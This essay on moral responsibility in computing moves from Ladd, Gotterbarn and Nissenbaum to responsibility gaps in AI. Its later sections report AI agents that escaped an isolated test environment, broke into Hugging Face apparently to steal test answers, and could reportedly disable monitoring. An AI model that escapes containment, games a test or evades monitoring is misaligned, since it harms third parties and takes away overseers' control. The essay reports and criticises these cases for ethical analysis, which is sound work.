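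The charge of altruism mostly doesn't apply to Ladd, who asked people to be concerned about harm to others, not to sacrifice their own interests to serve society. It is stronger against Gotterbarn's demand that professionals maximize good effects, because someone then has to decide which effects are good. Stieb also weakens the charge by defining self-interest roughly as Aristotle did, as a full and active life in accordance with reason and virtue, since someone who lived that way would presumably care about the patient under the X-ray machine.

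Stieb has a point about confusing efficient engineering with moral engineering, because the example Gotterbarn gives the most space, a clumsy set of input screens, is mainly a failure of craft. The X-ray program is different because it sent the device exactly where the technician told it to, and a patient died because the programmer had thought about the pole and not about the table. Even concern for the user's immediate safety might not have helped, since the user was, strictly speaking, the technician. Ladd could agree with Stieb that efficient engineering and moral engineering are different.

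The charge of vagueness does apply to Ladd. A programmer cannot work out from "the concern of people for people" how many contingencies to consider before a release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether manufacturers of mobile phones should have anticipated that people would use them in roadside bombs. Ladd's appeal to power helps in extreme cases, because a phone maker can do little about bombs, whereas the X-ray programmer could easily have added a confirmation step. Most cases fall in between and require judgment, which Ladd, unlike Stieb, was willing to rely on.

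Whether positive responsibility changes practice is an empirical question. Greer and Wolf provide a little evidence about the obstacles. They interviewed the heads of five computer science departments at American public universities and received 16 replies to the 150 surveys they sent to faculty. The heads said they were interested in ethics, but their priorities were reliable products and efficient teaching. One described pressure to spend the limited time making sure students could program before the next course. The sample is tiny, but the answers fit Gotterbarn's complaint about how universities train programmers.

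### Keeping people accountable

Ladd's emphasis on the future could suit people who would rather not discuss the past. Helen Nissenbaum, whom Gotterbarn quotes with approval, warned that if we stop pursuing blame and responsibility in complex cases, we accept "agentless mishaps and a general erosion of accountability". She identified four barriers to accountability in computing: the problem of many hands, the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the practice of owning software without accepting liability for it. Companies wrote long license agreements that asserted ownership of a program and disclaimed any accountability for its quality.

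Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from liability. Once a court has found someone to pay, others may feel excused, but she thought everyone who contributed to a harm should have to answer for their part in it. She applied this to lost time and inconvenience as well as to deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted people to assume that someone is at fault for a malfunction unless careful consideration shows otherwise. She also recommended strict liability for defective consumer software, under which victims can get compensation without proving fault.

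Nissenbaum's view is a needed correction to Ladd because it gives a patient injured by the Therac-25 standing to demand an explanation from the manufacturer. The patient would have no such standing if accountability existed only inside organizations, as Ladd thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the prospect of punishment may encourage a company to shift blame instead of making its products safer. Strict liability reduces this danger somewhat, because a company that has to pay either way gains less by arguing about fault.

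### Can a code of ethics help?

Ladd and Gotterbarn disagree most sharply about codes of ethics. Ladd subtitled his essay on the quest for a professional code "An Intellectual and Moral Confusion". It was one of a group of eight pieces in a 1985 anthology on computer ethics. Six of the eight presented the codes of computing associations, as Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* points out.

Judith Lichtenberg (1996), in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, quotes Ladd's main objection to codes of ethics, that imposing principles on others and calling them ethics contradicts "the notion of ethics itself". Ethics presumes that people are autonomous moral agents, so the rules an association lays down for its members are more like law. The objection follows naturally from Ladd's hostility to legalism.

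Gotterbarn presents the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice as an attempt to define positive responsibility for software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society had adopted the code in 1998. Gotterbarn and Miller later offered it as an aid for making decisions when ethical obligations conflict.

Lichtenberg replies that Ladd relies too much on the word "ethics". If the word is the problem, the association can call its document a code of conduct. Laws against murder also infringe autonomy, and nobody thinks this counts against them. A code creates a presumption in favor of complying, not a demand for blind obedience. A professional can override that presumption after reflection, preferably in public if the matter is important.

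Her most useful point for programmers is about how people describe their own actions. A professor who regularly makes passes at his students may never have put into words what he is doing. A rule that describes the behavior explicitly makes it harder for him to overlook. Similarly, the X-ray programmer seems to have thought of his job as moving a device along a pole. If a rule had required him to list everyone who might be in the device's path, he would have had to think of his job as moving a heavy object toward a table where people lie. He would still have been free to decide what to do about it, so it is hard to see what autonomy he would have lost.

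Such a rule has to be specific, however. Lichtenberg notes that the American Medical Association once condemned "sexual misconduct" without explaining it, so any doctor could assume that his own behavior did not count. Under a later version, sexual contact with a current patient is misconduct. A code of ethics that only required software engineers to serve the public good would be as vague as the earlier version. But people who write specific rules cannot list the hazards of machines that nobody has built yet, and an engineer who has complied with every rule may stop there, just as the missile contractor stopped at the specification. Ladd's worry about codes is most convincing here, because engineers can treat a code, like a job description, as the limit of their responsibility.

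## Who is responsible for preventing harm from AI, on Ladd's view?

Ladd wrote about ordinary computer programs, which follow instructions written by a person. Responsibility is harder to assign for a learning system, because much of its behavior comes from training rather than written instructions. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such systems create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, and nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning. He concluded that society must either do without learning machines or stop holding people responsible for what the machines do.

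*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021) treats Matthias's problem, which concerns blame, as one of four gaps. In two of the others, people cannot get an explanation, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient how the software reached a diagnosis, or a public agency cannot tell a citizen why a contractor's program made a mistake. The last is the "active responsibility gap", in which the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it from harming others.

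They illustrate this gap with two examples. A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that her products make life more comfortable and that protecting people's privacy from those products is not her responsibility. Soldiers with a new AI weapon know what international law requires but use the weapon illegally because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. The manager needs to learn that she has a responsibility, but more teaching would achieve little for the soldiers, who already know theirs.

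Merel Noorman connects Santoni de Sio and Mecacci to Ladd in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Noorman points out that they describe active responsibility much as Gotterbarn described positive responsibility, an idea he took from Ladd. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not cite Ladd themselves. Applying Ladd's view to today's AI companies extends it to cases he never discussed.

On that extended view, the choice Matthias presents is less stark. Unpredictability makes prevention harder, but people can still limit where a system runs, watch it and shut it off. Matthias also exaggerates the gap in blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager at a car company who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road is culpable for that decision, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular crash that followed.

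The responsibility gap may not be unique to AI either. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. If so, AI companies face the same problem Ladd found at Bhopal. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". These resemble the two things Ladd meant by power, knowledge and the ability to affect outcomes.

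### Meaningful human control

As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems for "meaningful human control", a phrase that first became popular in debates about autonomous weapons. Their version has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the whole system, including the people and organizations in it, responds to the reasons people have for using it. Noorman gives the example of a program that tells wolves from huskies to warn a farmer. If all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, the program may have learned to detect snow instead of wolves, and would then miss a wolf in a town. It could give the right answers for years without tracking the farmer's reason for using it.

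Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also recognize that they may have to answer for its behavior, and be capable of fulfilling that role. The condition rules out scapegoating someone who had no fair chance to prevent the harm. It also rules out an arrangement in which the drivers want to prevent accidents but lack the skill, while the managers have the technical ability but aren't motivated to use it.

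In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensing system failed. The legal process focused on the operator on board, who could have intervened and did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider this too simple. Uber had chosen to test unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had made the tests possible to attract technology companies. They think the company and the authorities were probably also culpable and owed the victim's relatives an explanation. They would consider the operator, Uber and the authorities again when working out who must do what to prevent another crash.

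Tracing requires only one responsible person, whereas Ladd wanted people to recognize that many can be responsible at once. The two are compatible if that person is treated like the engineer who owns the elevator review, whose colleagues remain responsible too. But no design can guarantee that people will care about what they control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this and call for a "culture of responsibility" comparable to the safety culture that the aviation industry built over many years.

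### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents when they got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning that it interfered with rights that a community shares.

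Matthias's argument would give OpenAI an excuse, since nobody had told the agents to do what they did. But Bonta said at his press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). Ladd would have agreed, because he thought it was nonsense to ascribe moral responsibility to technological systems.

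The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's NPR report, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A court can establish how many of these incidents happened before July. The more there were, the weaker OpenAI's excuse, because a company that had already lost control of its agents twenty times would have had reason to expect it to happen again.

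The break-in also looks like a failure of meaningful human control. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI wanted to find out how skilled the agents were, and stolen answers would not have shown that. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to Bonta. That is long enough for a person to notice and stop it, if someone has that job and the means to do it.

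A suit can settle whether OpenAI broke the law, whether it misled the public and what it must pay. Bonta wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that liability may not deter companies that can easily pay, so whether the penalties would deter OpenAI depends a good deal on how the court counts violations.

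Bonta is also asking for an order that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. Such an order concerns future conduct, so the suit does more than assign blame, but the order can bind only the defendants. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a poor defense against blame, because other laboratories' failings do not cancel OpenAI's. But if it is true, all of those laboratories have a responsibility to check their own test environments now, whatever the court decides about OpenAI.

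Hugging Face has a forward-looking responsibility too, because it can protect its servers and its customers depend on it to do so. This does not mean it is to blame for the July attack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice objects that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. The objection is fair, but it concerns who should pay. Hugging Face could strengthen its defenses at OpenAI's expense.

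Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including a report that its internal agents could disable monitoring and a research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may decide to publish less as a result, although his complaint about the undisclosed incidents also gives them a reason not to hide incidents.

The suit may not settle how much isolation is enough, or which dangerous abilities laboratories should test. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Giving up such tests would also carry a risk, because a laboratory that never tests whether a model can hack will release it without knowing.

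### Two proposals to slow down

In the same month as the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An employee may know a lot about an unreleased model but usually has little power over it, and can lose their job for speaking up. Speaking up is easier alongside a thousand others. Ladd thought every citizen should call attention to hazards, and the signers were doing so.

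Signing the letter does not transfer an engineer's responsibility to the government, and she would remain responsible even if the government failed to act. If she approved a badly isolated test the morning after signing, she would be neglecting the part of the problem she could do most about.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has more power than any of the signers. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the view that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. This is close to Ladd's reason for grounding responsibility in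 power, since people who can change the odds cannot treat a disaster as bad luck.

Amodei wants laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. He would give the government power to block risky training, and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait.

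Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry or its leading companies turn regulation to their own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was, in his view, winning the race.

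The charge is stronger against some of the rules than others. Risk assessments and outside tests may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they could protect Anthropic from new competitors. A wait that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the leader ahead. But a government power to block training would threaten Anthropic more than it would threaten a start-up, because Anthropic trains some of the most powerful models.

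Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's interests, the rules could still prevent harm. Amodei's knowledge gives him a responsibility to say what he thinks is dangerous and what would help, but not the authority to decide for everyone else. Since many people share the responsibility, Congress can take his warning seriously and have someone without a stake in Anthropic write the rules.

### What each party owes

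The laboratory has the most responsibility for preventing harm because it has the most power and usually the most knowledge. It can isolate a test, stop it or hold back a model without asking anyone's permission. Its employees owe it careful work, and they owe the public a warning if it ignores a serious danger. A manager who can cancel a test has more responsibility than an engineer who can only object to it.

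An outside evaluator may understand the tests as well as the laboratory does, but it can examine only what the laboratory makes available and usually cannot stop a release. It should therefore publish its findings and say what it could not examine. Otherwise a laboratory could treat a passed evaluation as proof that it had nothing more to do, as the missile contractor did with the specification.

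The government can force a company to stop, which no evaluator can, but it knows less and acts slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) warns that AI could go from a toy to something transformative in the several years Congress may need to pass a law. If he is right, a government that waits for certainty will act too late. The government owes the public an effort to learn about the danger in advance, for example by putting evaluators inside the laboratories.

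### Where Ladd's view runs out

Competition can make one laboratory's restraint ineffective. Suppose four laboratories each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 18.5 percent (1 − 0.95⁴). If one laboratory stops its risky work, the chance falls to 14.3 percent (1 − 0.95³). But if the other three hurry to take its place and each one's risk rises to 6.6 percent, the chance returns to about 18.5 percent.

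The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument from competition depends on how rivals respond. Competition is a fairly good reason not to pause alone. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. But competition is a poor excuse for a badly isolated test, because a laboratory that secures its tests gives its rivals little reason to take more risks. A laboratory that cannot reduce the danger by itself can still press for rules that bind every laboratory. On Ladd's view, this makes Amodei's lobbying part of his responsibility, even if it also serves his company.

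Ladd's view also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if people took reasonable precautions. They would likewise accept AI if its risks were as low as technically feasible and fairly distributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe they have done enough when the public disagrees. They note that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical negligence.

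"The concern of people for people" cannot settle this dispute, because it gives reasons for speed as well as caution. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who cares about patients like his father has a reason to build AI quickly, but the same person may also want to slow down out of concern for the victims of a disaster. A legislature still has to decide how much risk to permit, and those who bear the risk should have a say.

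Finally, if everyone is responsible for preventing harm from AI, the most powerful can avoid their own responsibility by pointing to everyone else's. Ladd answers that responsibility grows with power, but a laboratory may not apply that principle to itself. Liability works better here because a court can name the party that failed and make it compensate the victims, whether or not that party cares about anyone. Forward-looking responsibility does not give victims compensation.

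The law can also compel people to reveal what they know. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of the state's investigation. A worried citizen could only have written to the company. Even this power has limits, since Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling.

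But people are usually held liable only after the harm is done. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that they cannot be held liable for risky behavior that causes no provable harm. California opened its formal investigation only after the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, the state might never have learned how often the company had lost control of them.
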